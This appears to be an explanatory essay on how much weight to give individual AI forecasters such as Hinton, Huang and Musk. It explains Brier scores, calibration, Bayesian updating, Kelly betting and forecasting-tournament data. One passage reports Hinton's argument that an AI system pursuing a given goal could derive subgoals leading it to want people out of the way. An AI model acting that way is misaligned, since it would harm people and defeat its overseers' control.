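# Which signals should warrant deference to individual technology forecasters

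## Prophets, signals and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Specialists use surveys, trend lines and tournaments. Most people, though, encounter forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in news about a famous person, and they decide how much to believe the forecast based on what they know about that person.

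Danish newspaper readers faced that decision on 13 November 2026. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), an article in the newspaper B.T., reported that Geoffrey Hinton would warn an informal summit of the European Council about "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Its headline, in translation, was "Nobel-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His work on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, underlies most current AI. Most B.T. readers cannot check a claim about superintelligence but will recognise the Nobel Prize.

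Hinton's usual estimate is a 10% to 20% risk of AI destroying humanity at some point in "the coming decades" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Huang told CBS News that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). The two men disagreed, but their estimates cover different periods and neither offered a calculation. Hinton himself had told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

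### Deference, weight and the four signals

A technology prophet is a person whose public predictions about a technology carry weight because of who makes them. Journalists use the phrase with some scorn, as in VentureBeat's *The future of AI is unknown*, which discusses the influence of "tech prophets" on AI policy. The word is neutral here, since a prophet may turn out to be right.

Deferring to someone means moving one's own probability towards theirs because they hold it, apart from any arguments they offer. A forecast's weight is the share it gets when a reader combines it with other forecasts. Suppose a reader puts the probability of some AI catastrophe at 2% and gives Hinton's 10% a weight of one quarter. Her new estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

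The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, considers some deference reasonable, especially for people who know little about AI or have spent little time on the arguments. Heads of institutions defer too. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a warning about the risk of extinction from AI that Hinton and many other experts signed. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed AI governance initiatives in direct response. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, grant that leaders have good reasons to listen, because regulation needs the cooperation of the companies and scientists involved and most of the public understands little about how AI works. But they observe that Guterres presented the statement as the uniform view of experts, when experts disagreed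 deeply.

A signal is an observable trait of a forecaster that a listener takes as evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Four signals come up often in arguments about AI, and each has some merit.

Sincerity matters because many people who talk about AI gain from what they say. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, suspects that Elon Musk's optimistic dates serve to lift share prices, and also remarks on how confident and sincere Musk sounds. Huang has suggested that some talk of doom drums up business for cybersecurity firms. Giving something up is better evidence of sincerity than tone of voice. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned shortly before its stock market flotation and said that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. *“AI教父”辛顿*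 (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes Coxon's claim that the fear was not a marketing gimmick and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to it in private. The resignation is good evidence that Coxon believes the 10% figure, but it doesn't show how Coxon arrived at it.

Wealth also appeals to listeners. Anyone can make a prediction, but an investor or founder who grew rich has bet real money and won. When Musk said that AI might surpass human intelligence within five years, Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, explained to small British firms what "the trillionaire's forecast" meant for their decision to adopt AI. People can also stake their careers. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls acquaintances who staked most of their careers on AI becoming hugely important. Matthews thought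 this a bad bet at the time and never imagined how well it would pay off. That is a fair point in favour of people with something to lose, but Matthews starts from people whose bet succeeded, so the example cannot show how often such bets fail.

An inventor has detailed knowledge of the technology. In the 1970s and 1980s most AI researchers tried to build intelligence from logic and explicit rules, and many thought neural networks were a dead end. Hinton kept working on them, as National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) recounts, and he was right. In 2012 he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, a network that broke the records in image recognition. Fisher and Severini doubt that this kind of knowledge extends to the forecasts now in dispute. They argue that a detailed understanding of today's systems settles little about artificial general intelligence (AI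 that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks), because nobody has built it yet. They cite Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood more than on technical points, and that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed".

The case for intelligence is the simplest. Clever people handle numbers well, learn unfamiliar subjects quickly and are more likely to notice flaws in an argument. There is also direct evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a team of thousands of volunteers that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists intelligence among the traits of the project's accurate forecasters, although past accuracy comes first.

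### Arguments, warnings and probabilities

Hinton's statements in autumn 2026 mixed an argument, a warning and a probability, and a listener can accept any one while rejecting the others.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's argument that AI systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal people give them. To achieve it, a system may derive intermediate goals of its own, and one of these could lead it to want people out of the way, even without a malicious user. Anyone who weighs these steps and finds them convincing has learned something from Hinton without deferring to him, and his Nobel Prize does not make the logic stronger. A listener who cannot tell whether real systems form such goals may still defer to him on that premise, but it is a narrow factual question that other specialists can test.

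A warning is a call to take a danger seriously and act on it. Hinton answered Huang by saying that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Constantin reports that on the day that interview appeared, Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. A warning like this can be worth heeding over a wide range of probabilities. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a disaster that costs L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster is above C/L. If the disaster costs a thousand times as much as the precaution, the threshold is 0.1%, so the decision is the same whether the risk is 1% or 10%. At Huang's 0%, the precaution would not be worth taking, so it matters whether anyone should defer to his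 estimate.

A probability is a number attached to a defined event, and it is the only one of the three that deference applies to. The listener has the number but cannot derive it, and must decide how far to move toward it. Hinton's figure only roughly fits this definition. Constantin describes the event as the end of humanity, whereas Scribner describes it as societal collapse, which could happen with billions of people still alive. "The coming decades" is not a specific date either. In a BBC interview in September, 凤凰网 reported, Hinton said that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody really knew how to make a sound one. The B.T. headline uses the verb "warns", but "will kill us in three years" is a prediction with a probability of 100%.

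### Scoring a forecast

Testing whether a trait goes with accuracy requires a way to measure accuracy, and vague forecasts can't be scored. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. According to AI Impacts, the man who wrote those words meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy thought they meant much better odds. If the Joint Chiefs had put the chance at 25%, Kennedy would have understood the forecast, and historians could have scored it.

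A forecast can also be scored only once it has resolved, meaning that its outcome is known and it was precise enough for a judge to call it right or wrong. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus counts that as a miss. On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that three weeks later he expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. A judge can use those dates but will have trouble with "anything" and "all fields". A person's track record consists of all their resolved predictions, including misses, so someone who never gives dates or clear terms does not build one. Huang's remark that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong therefore cannot apply to Hinton's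 10% to 20%, which has not resolved and which nobody would be left to score if the bad outcome happened.

The usual measure for forecasts that do resolve is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. On a two-outcome question, a forecaster who gave 75% to what happened, and so 25% to what did not, scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. A forecaster who gave 50% to each outcome scores 0.5 whatever happens, and one who gave 95% to something that did not happen scores 1.805.

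| Probability given to the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 |

A forecaster who says 0% where another says 10% scores only 0.02 better if the event doesn't happen, but 0.38 worse if it does. Over many such questions, the forecaster who says 0% scores better overall only if fewer than 5% of the events happen.

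Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score over many such questions is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who is right on three questions out of four averages 0.375 by saying 75% each time and 0.455 by saying 95% each time. The second score is not far from the 0.5 that anyone can get by saying 50% to everything.

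That second forecaster is badly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. For the top 2% of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the two differed by about one percentage point on average, on questions about world politics that mostly closed within a year or so. But good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and an average score of 0.42. Another says 60% on 40 of those days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Her calibration is just as good, but her forecasts also help people decide when to carry an umbrella, and her average score is 0.30.

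### What a trait has to add

Once many people have scores, a researcher can test whether those with more of some trait score better. The usual summary is a correlation, written r, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together across people. At 0 the trait and accuracy have no straight-line relationship, and at 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line. Suppose both measures follow a bell curve and two forecasters are picked at random. The one with more of the trait will be the more accurate about 56% of the time if the correlation is 0.2 and about 67% of the time if it is 0.5, compared with 50% by chance. Lower Brier scores are better, so a trait that goes with accuracy has a *negative* correlation with Brier scores.

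A correlation between a trait and accuracy isn't enough to decide how much weight to give a forecaster, because listeners usually know more about the forecaster than that one trait. Suppose inventors forecast better only because they follow the research closely. Someone who already knows that a forecaster follows the research closely then learns nothing more about their accuracy from the prize or the patent. Similarly, a reader may already have seen the median forecast of several hundred AI researchers, a group that has tended to underestimate AI. Many of them know what Hinton knows, and many have heard his case, so his 10% estimate should change that reader's view only as far as it reflects something the median doesn't.

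So the test for sincerity, wealth, inventive success and intelligence is how much knowing the trait improves a listener's guess about the person's accuracy, given the other information available.

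## When a trait is evidence of accuracy

Researchers can use the correlation between a trait and accuracy across many people to estimate one person's accuracy. They express both in standard deviations, a unit of spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 2% are more than two above it. Most IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average. If the trait correlates with accuracy at r, and someone is z standard deviations above average on the trait, the best guess is that their accuracy is r × z standard deviations above average.

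Because r is below 1 in practice, a forecaster's predicted accuracy is always closer to average than their trait score. With r = 0.23, someone two standard deviations above average on the trait (z = 2) has a predicted accuracy 0.46 standard deviations above average. Actual accuracy varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.97, which is almost as much as it varies among forecasters in general. Most of the variation in accuracy therefore comes from something other than the trait.

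The same model gives the chance that this person forecasts better than a peer picked at random. On average, the gap between their accuracy scores is r × z. The gap's standard deviation is √(2 − r²), because it combines the scatter of the person's accuracy around the guess (variance 1 − r²) with the spread of accuracy among peers (variance 1). Here the average gap is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 1.40, so the person has about a 63% chance of being the better forecaster.

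| Correlation r | Best guess of accuracy at z = 2 | Chance of beating a random peer | Chance that someone at z = 2.5 beats someone at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.46 above average | 63% | 53% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 above average | 72% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 1.50 above average | 89% | 66% |

The last column matters most for technology forecasters. Hardly anyone becomes a famous voice on AI without being clever, so a listener choosing between two of them is comparing two highly intelligent people. At a correlation of 0.40, someone with an IQ of 137 or 138 will be more accurate than someone with an IQ of 130 only 56% of the time. Statisticians call this range restriction. Among people more than two standard deviations above average on a trait, the trait's own standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.34, and a correlation of 0.40 in the whole population shrinks to about 0.15. Intelligence may therefore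 be a poor reason to prefer Hinton's forecast to Huang's, even if it is a good reason to prefer it to a random stranger's.

The formula also assumes that r was measured on questions like the one at hand. A correlation that holds for forecasts of elections within the next year may be weaker or absent for forecasts of AI's effects over several decades.

### One hit among many callers

Intelligence varies smoothly from person to person, but a reputation for foresight often rests on one spectacular success. Bayes' rule is better suited to that kind of evidence. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

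Imagine 1,000 people who each make a bold call, a prediction that most others consider improbable. Ten of them are skilled, and 30% of their bold calls come true, compared with 5% for the other 990. On average, 3 skilled people and 49.5 unskilled people will be right, so someone who has made one correct bold call has a 3/52.5, or about 6%, chance of being skilled. If everyone then makes a second, unrelated bold call, an average of 0.9 skilled people and about 2.5 unskilled people will be right both times, so someone who was right twice has about a 27% chance of being skilled.

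| Independent hits in a row | Chance of skill | Chance that the next bold call comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 6% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 69% | 22% |

Each hit multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled by 6 (30% divided by 5%). But skilled forecasters are so rare that a single hit barely raises the chance that their next call will be right.

Hits should be counted separately only if they are independent. AlexNet, the Nobel Prize and the commercial success of today's AI all count in Hinton's favour, but they rest largely on one judgement, that neural networks would work. A listener who counts them as three hits would put the chance that he is skilled at 69%, when the evidence may support something closer to 6%. Misses lower the estimate. Someone with two hits in twenty bold calls has a 0.15% chance of being skilled, lower than that of a person the listener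 knows nothing about, because a skilled person would have had about six hits. Someone who read a newspaper profile that mentioned only the two hits would put the chance at 27%.

The 5% figure assumes that luck can often produce a hit, which isn't true of some achievements. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of the first attempts to land a spacecraft on the moon. Rocket scientists had indefinitely many series of steps to choose from, and nobody was likely to guess one that worked. If unskilled people succeed only 0.1% of the time, a single success raises the probability that someone is skilled to 75%. An invention that works is therefore much better evidence of ability than a correct yes-or-no prediction.

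An inventor's achievements are evidence of the ability to invent, but not necessarily of the ability to forecast. *What Do Experts Know?*, a philosophical paper on expert opinion, warns against treating partial expertise as global expertise, a warning that clearly applies to inventors who forecast. Whether AI systems will destroy humanity depends on both how neural networks behave and what governments and companies do. Hinton's knowledge helps with the first question but may not help at all with the second.

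### Wealth as a record of bets

People who grew rich by betting on the future have a track record of a kind. Economists have studied when wealth would separate accurate people from inaccurate ones. According to the market selection hypothesis, traders who misjudge the odds lose money to traders who judge them well, until the accurate traders own nearly everything.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, work out when this holds. The main condition is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible outcome. Whether a person's share of wealth survives in the long run then depends only on the accuracy of their beliefs and their discount factor, a measure of patience. All else equal, the market selects for people who learn by Bayes' rule and did not rule out the truth at the start. But people are rarely equally patient, and a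 patient saver with slightly wrong beliefs can outlast an impatient one whose beliefs are right. When markets are incomplete, other features of people's preferences can also decide who survives, and the hypothesis fails. In later work, Blume and Easley found that even in complete markets their earlier conditions for survival were necessary but not sufficient.

Real markets are incomplete, so people cannot bet directly on every forecast. A person who thinks that AI will cause mass unemployment in 2031 can buy shares in AI companies or sell shares in employment agencies, but the prices of both also depend on interest rates, competitors, management and much else, so the person's resulting wealth reflects that belief only imperfectly.

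In a simpler setting, the link between wealth and accuracy is exact. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market in shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Each trader follows the Kelly criterion, a staking rule that maximises the long-run growth of wealth. Suppose a share costs m and a trader believes the event has probability p. If p is greater than m, the trader spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on shares. If p is less than m, they bet a fraction (m − p)/m on the opposite outcome.

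Suppose Ann and Bob each own half the wealth in such a market. Ann gives the event an 80% chance and Bob gives it 50%. Their bets match at a price equal to the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, here 0.65. Ann stakes 0.15/0.35 = 43% of her wealth and Bob stakes 0.15/0.65 = 23% of his. If the event happens, Ann wins Bob's stake, and her share of the total wealth rises from 0.5 to 0.615.

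Bayes' rule gives the same number. If a listener starts out thinking Ann and Bob are equally likely to have the right probability, then after the event the listener's probability for Ann is 0.5 × 0.8/0.65 = 0.615. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, in general, traders' wealth shares change in the same way as the weights a careful listener would give them. After each bet, a trader's share is multiplied by p/m if the event happened and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it did not, where p is the trader's probability and m is the market price.

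Over many bets this process works well. If eight of ten similar events happen, Ann's share rises to 87%, and if sixteen of twenty happen, it reaches 98%. If only five of ten happen, it falls to 10%. In one simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and fixed beliefs chosen at random. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those whose belief was near two thirds, and the distribution of wealth matched what Bayes' rule would give. Because the traders' beliefs were fixed, the market price improved only because money moved to those who were closer to the truth.

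A founder's fortune usually comes from one company, so it resembles a single round of this game. A Kelly bettor who gives a venture a 30% chance of success when the market price implies 5% stakes 26% of her wealth. If the venture succeeds, she ends up with six times her original wealth. One hit multiplied the odds of skill among the 1,000 callers by the same factor, which left the chance of skill at only 6%.

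Real founders often stake far more than Kelly bettors would. A founder who put everything into the same venture would end up twenty times richer if it succeeded, just like a Kelly bettor who had been certain of success. Their fortune would then overstate the quality of their judgement. Most people who bet this way lose everything, even when they are right about the odds, so journalists don't seek their forecasts about AI. A listener also needs to know what a bettor started with, because a 60% share is impressive if it began at 10% and unimpressive if it began at 59%.

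Cautious betting can also weaken the link between wealth and accuracy. Many bettors stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of the bettor's own probability p and the market's probability m. A reader who gives Hinton's estimate a weight of one quarter is averaging in the same way. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread much more evenly than Bayes' rule would spread it, so being rich was weaker evidence of having been right.

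Wealth is therefore good evidence of accuracy when someone whose starting wealth is known made it through many separate bets on questions like the one now in dispute. An investor with a long public record of trades might meet these conditions, but the founder of one very successful company does not.

### Voices that share their errors

Prophets often agree with each other, and a listener may feel that every new voice adds to the case. How much it adds depends on whether the speakers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them correlate at r. Averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of what it is for one person. Averaging m independent forecasters reduces it to 1/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

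m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. Two are worth 1.25 and a hundred are worth 1.66. No group, however large, can be worth more than 1/r, where r is the correlation, which gives a limit of 1.67 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed such limits for normally distributed errors and found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. So two truly independent forecasters should outweigh ten who have all read the same papers, if all twelve are equally accurate.

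Shared information is a common reason for shared errors, and *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision maker should combine the judgments of experts who share information. AI researchers see the same benchmark results and trend lines, so if the trend lines mislead, they mislead most of the field at once. Nobody knows the correlation for AI forecasts precisely, because too few long-range ones have resolved. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, and at 0.2 the same ten people would count as 3.6 independent forecasters.

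Goldman reaches a similar result for beliefs that are either true or false. He imagines a leader whose followers believe whatever the leader believes. Learning that a follower agrees adds nothing to learning the leader's view, even though every follower is exactly as reliable as the leader. If a colleague instead repeats the leader's opinion 80% of the time, whether it is true or false, the colleague's agreement still adds no evidence. If the colleague would repeat it 80% of the time when it is true but only 40% of the time when it is false, agreement doubles the odds that it is true.

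A listener should ask how each person came to the opinion. A researcher who agrees with Hinton after testing his argument about intermediate goals on real systems adds a good deal of evidence, while one who agrees only because of Hinton's reputation adds none, however sincere, rich or clever.

### What a layperson can check

Goldman's paper is about what he calls the novice/expert problem, in which two putative experts disagree and the novice has no opinions on the subject firm enough to judge them by. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might still justify trusting one expert more, and the four signals are more relevant to some of these sources than to others.

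| Goldman's source of evidence | Signals that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give | Intelligence, so far as it shows in debate |
| Agreement from other experts | None |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Inventive success, through prizes and posts |
| Interests and biases | Sincerity, usually in the expert's favour; wealth, often against |
| Past track record | Inventive success and wealth, as records with few entries |

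Novices often cannot check the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks they can learn from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, since coaching can produce them. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can earn a lot of money from it. That warning applies to a confident, sincere manner on television.

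Interests can distort people's opinions even when they aren't lying. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, but dishonest researchers probably don't account for all the rest. Knowing that a forecaster is sincere is useful because it rules out deliberate deception, but a sincere chief executive whose company sells AI chips can still underestimate the dangers of AI, and a sincere campaigner can overestimate them.

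Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence for judging experts. A claim that takes expertise to assess now may take none later. For example, in 2001 only astronomers could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. People who repeatedly get such claims right before everyone else can see the answer must know something. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can also give some credit to the people those experts trained or vouch for. Anyone can now check Musk's guess about 2025, but not yet Hinton's 10% to 20%.

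Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally know experts' track records. Some philosophers are more pessimistic. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of answering the disputed question themselves, and also doubts that judging the experts' reliability will consistently leave them better justified. These doubts are strong objections to relying on debates and credentials, because a novice needs some grasp of the field to tell a real rebuttal from an empty one, or a relevant prize from an irrelevant one. They have less force against resolved predictions, which a novice can mostly judge by checking a clear outcome against a date, but most forecasters' long-range claims about AI lack both.

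### Deferring to information or to reasoning

A listener who has found a trustworthy person still has to decide what to defer to. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for deferring to people. They may have information that we lack, or they may be better than we are at working out what a body of information implies. A judge relies on an eyewitness for the first reason and on a forensic psychiatrist for the second, even though the psychiatrist may know less about the crime than the judge does.

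A listener can adopt a forecaster's probability unchanged if the forecaster reasons well and has all the listener's information and more. If the forecaster merely reasons better, the listener should first adjust for whatever the forecaster doesn't know. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says roughly that you should believe what you expect the adviser would believe if she had your extra evidence. Suppose a superforecaster, one of the most accurate people in a forecasting tournament, gives a 60% chance that a company will release a new model this year. An employee of the company knows that the launch has slipped to next spring. The employee may be a much worse forecaster, but should still use the probability the superforecaster would give after hearing about the delay, perhaps 5%.

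Intelligence is mainly evidence of good reasoning, and wealth is mainly evidence of good information, since the owner of an AI company can see unreleased models and internal test results. Inventive success is evidence of both, but mainly within the inventor's own field. Sincerity is evidence of neither, but it is a reason to think that forecasters believe the numbers they state, and without that a listener has nothing to defer to. An advantage in information tends to be temporary. Once the company publishes its results, the owner's next forecast deserves no extra weight because the owner saw them first, whereas skill in reasoning carries over to new questions.

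A listener usually receives a single number and can't tell how much of it comes from private information and how much from good or bad reasoning. A company founder who gives a 20% chance of disaster may have seen alarming test results, or may be a pessimist who has seen nothing unusual. Listeners can use Hall's distinction to decide what to ask, but they can get an answer only if the forecaster explains the forecast.

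Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, also criticises the usual models, in which a layperson adopts the expert's probability, for treating experts as calibrated when real ones are not. Roussos thinks this often does little harm, because a layperson who adopts an imperfect expert's number will usually still do better than one who keeps an uninformed number. This defence is strongest where experts have a record of being roughly right, as weather forecasters do, and weaker for claims about AI in the coming decades.

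Some claims also cast doubt on the person who makes them. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on outrageous expert judgements, gives the example of an expert who announces that it will rain millstones tomorrow. Nobody should believe the forecast, and most people would sensibly conclude that something is wrong with the expert. Extreme probabilities, such as Huang's zero and the 100% in the B.T. headline, are likewise some evidence of poor calibration, though they cast milder doubt on the forecaster.

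Disagreement is harder still for these models. A reader who adopts Hinton's 10% and then hears Huang's zero ends up at zero, and one who hears them in the opposite order ends up at 10%, if we set aside that the two estimates cover different periods. Roussos considers an alternative in which the listener treats each report as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. This gives an answer whatever the order, but the listener must decide in advance how likely every expert is to say every number, both if the event will happen and if it won't, which no policymaker can do. A weighted average is a workable shortcut, but the weights must come from elsewhere, most directly from each person's past accuracy.

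## Forecasting tournaments and the value of intelligence

Weighting people by past accuracy requires a group who have all answered similar questions and had each answer scored. Forecasting tournaments provide such groups. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who ran the Good Judgment Project, also gave their volunteers intelligence tests, so their data show whether volunteers who did better on the tests also forecast better.

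### Intelligence and effort in the Good Judgment Project

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed the first two years of the tournament, from September 2011 to April 2013. Forecasters were asked, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by a certain date. They could revise their probabilities until a question closed, which took 109 days on average. To get stable estimates of skill, Mellers and colleagues included only the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. They answered 121 of the 199 questions on average.

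Their average Brier score was 0.30. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so a person who picked easy ones could get a misleadingly good score. Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores to correct for this, measuring how far each person's score on a question was above or below the average for that question. In this table, a negative correlation means that people with more of the trait forecast better.

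| Trait, condition or behaviour | Correlation with standardised Brier score |
|---|---|
| Frequency of updating forecasts | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

In Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning, people pick the shape that completes a pattern. The cognitive reflection test asks questions whose obvious answer is wrong. A questionnaire measures actively open-minded thinking, which is people's willingness to consider evidence against their own views. Of the intelligence tests, Raven's matrices had the strongest correlation with forecasting error, and combining the tests into one score did no better (−0.22). With a correlation of this size, even someone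 with a very high score has only a modest edge over a randomly chosen volunteer.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of about 15, whose members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. Team assignment predicted accuracy better than scores on the Raven's intelligence test did. Because the assignment was random, the teamwork itself must have improved the forecasts. It is less certain that intelligence itself improved them, since more intelligent people may also differ from others in their interest in politics or their free time.

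Updating had the strongest link with accuracy, but partly because of how the scoring works. A person's score on a question averages over all their forecasts, so someone who revises as news comes in benefits from the later information. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other links stayed strong. Frequent updating is therefore probably a reason to trust someone's latest estimate more, but not their first. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) found in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that, among 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone, those who revised in large jumps tended to be less accurate on other questions (a correlation of 0.45 with the Brier score). Tetlock has written that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does,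 but AI Impacts found no data behind that ratio. In the table, the correlation for updating is about twice that for Raven's matrices.

Mellers and colleagues also found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together accounted for about 10% of the variance in volunteers' accuracy, while updating and deliberation time accounted for about 29%. Adding teamwork and training to updating and deliberation time raised the figure to 34%, and adding the three traits as well raised it to 41%. The traits therefore explained only seven percentage points more of the variance once the other four variables were included.

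The link with intelligence also weakened over time. Raven's scores correlated at −0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had reasoned that such a fall would suggest that practice levels out differences in ability, at least among people as able as these. That is plausible, though two years of data can't rule out other causes, such as a change in who was still trying hard. These forecasters were scored regularly, so a technologist who has made public predictions for decades without scoring them hasn't had the same practice.

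### Able volunteers and the general population

The project's volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. On cognitive reflection they scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Because the volunteers' scores covered a narrower range than the public's, the correlation is probably stronger than −0.23 in the wider population.

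Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, found a much stronger link. They recruited 170 people on Facebook, gave them about 103 minutes of cognitive tests, and asked them to forecast 15 quantities in economics, politics and entertainment. Test performance correlated at about −0.7 with forecast error. Eight months later, they repeated the study with 1,194 people and 36 questions, and the correlation was −0.67.

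The volunteers' ability alone cannot explain the gap between −0.7 and −0.22. A correlation of −0.7 in the general population would shrink to −0.22 only if the Good Judgment volunteers varied in ability less than a quarter as much as people in general. But their Raven's scores ran from 0 to 12, the full range of the test, so they cannot have been that similar. The tasks also differed, since Merkle and colleagues asked people to project a series of numbers forward, which resembles some of the tests, while the project's volunteers could spend weeks reading the news and revising their forecasts. A long set of tests also measures ability more precisely than a few short ones. People who rush through an online survey will probably do badly on both the tests and the forecasts, which would strengthen the correlation.

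Merkle and colleagues found that the tests were generally more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones. They are therefore good for ruling people out but less useful for choosing between two able people. A short set of tests keeps most of the predictive value, since one that took about 17 minutes still correlated at −0.61 with forecast error.

A later paper, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, describes a one-hour test for general use that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. Sensitivity to base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) and reasoning by Bayes' rule helped predict accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Part of the test consists of real forecasting questions, so a score is partly a small track record. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters.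 But a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so selecting only the top quarter would have excluded them. According to a commentary of the same name in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, the test is especially good at identifying the worst forecasters. Prominent AI forecasters could take the test in an hour and publish their scores.

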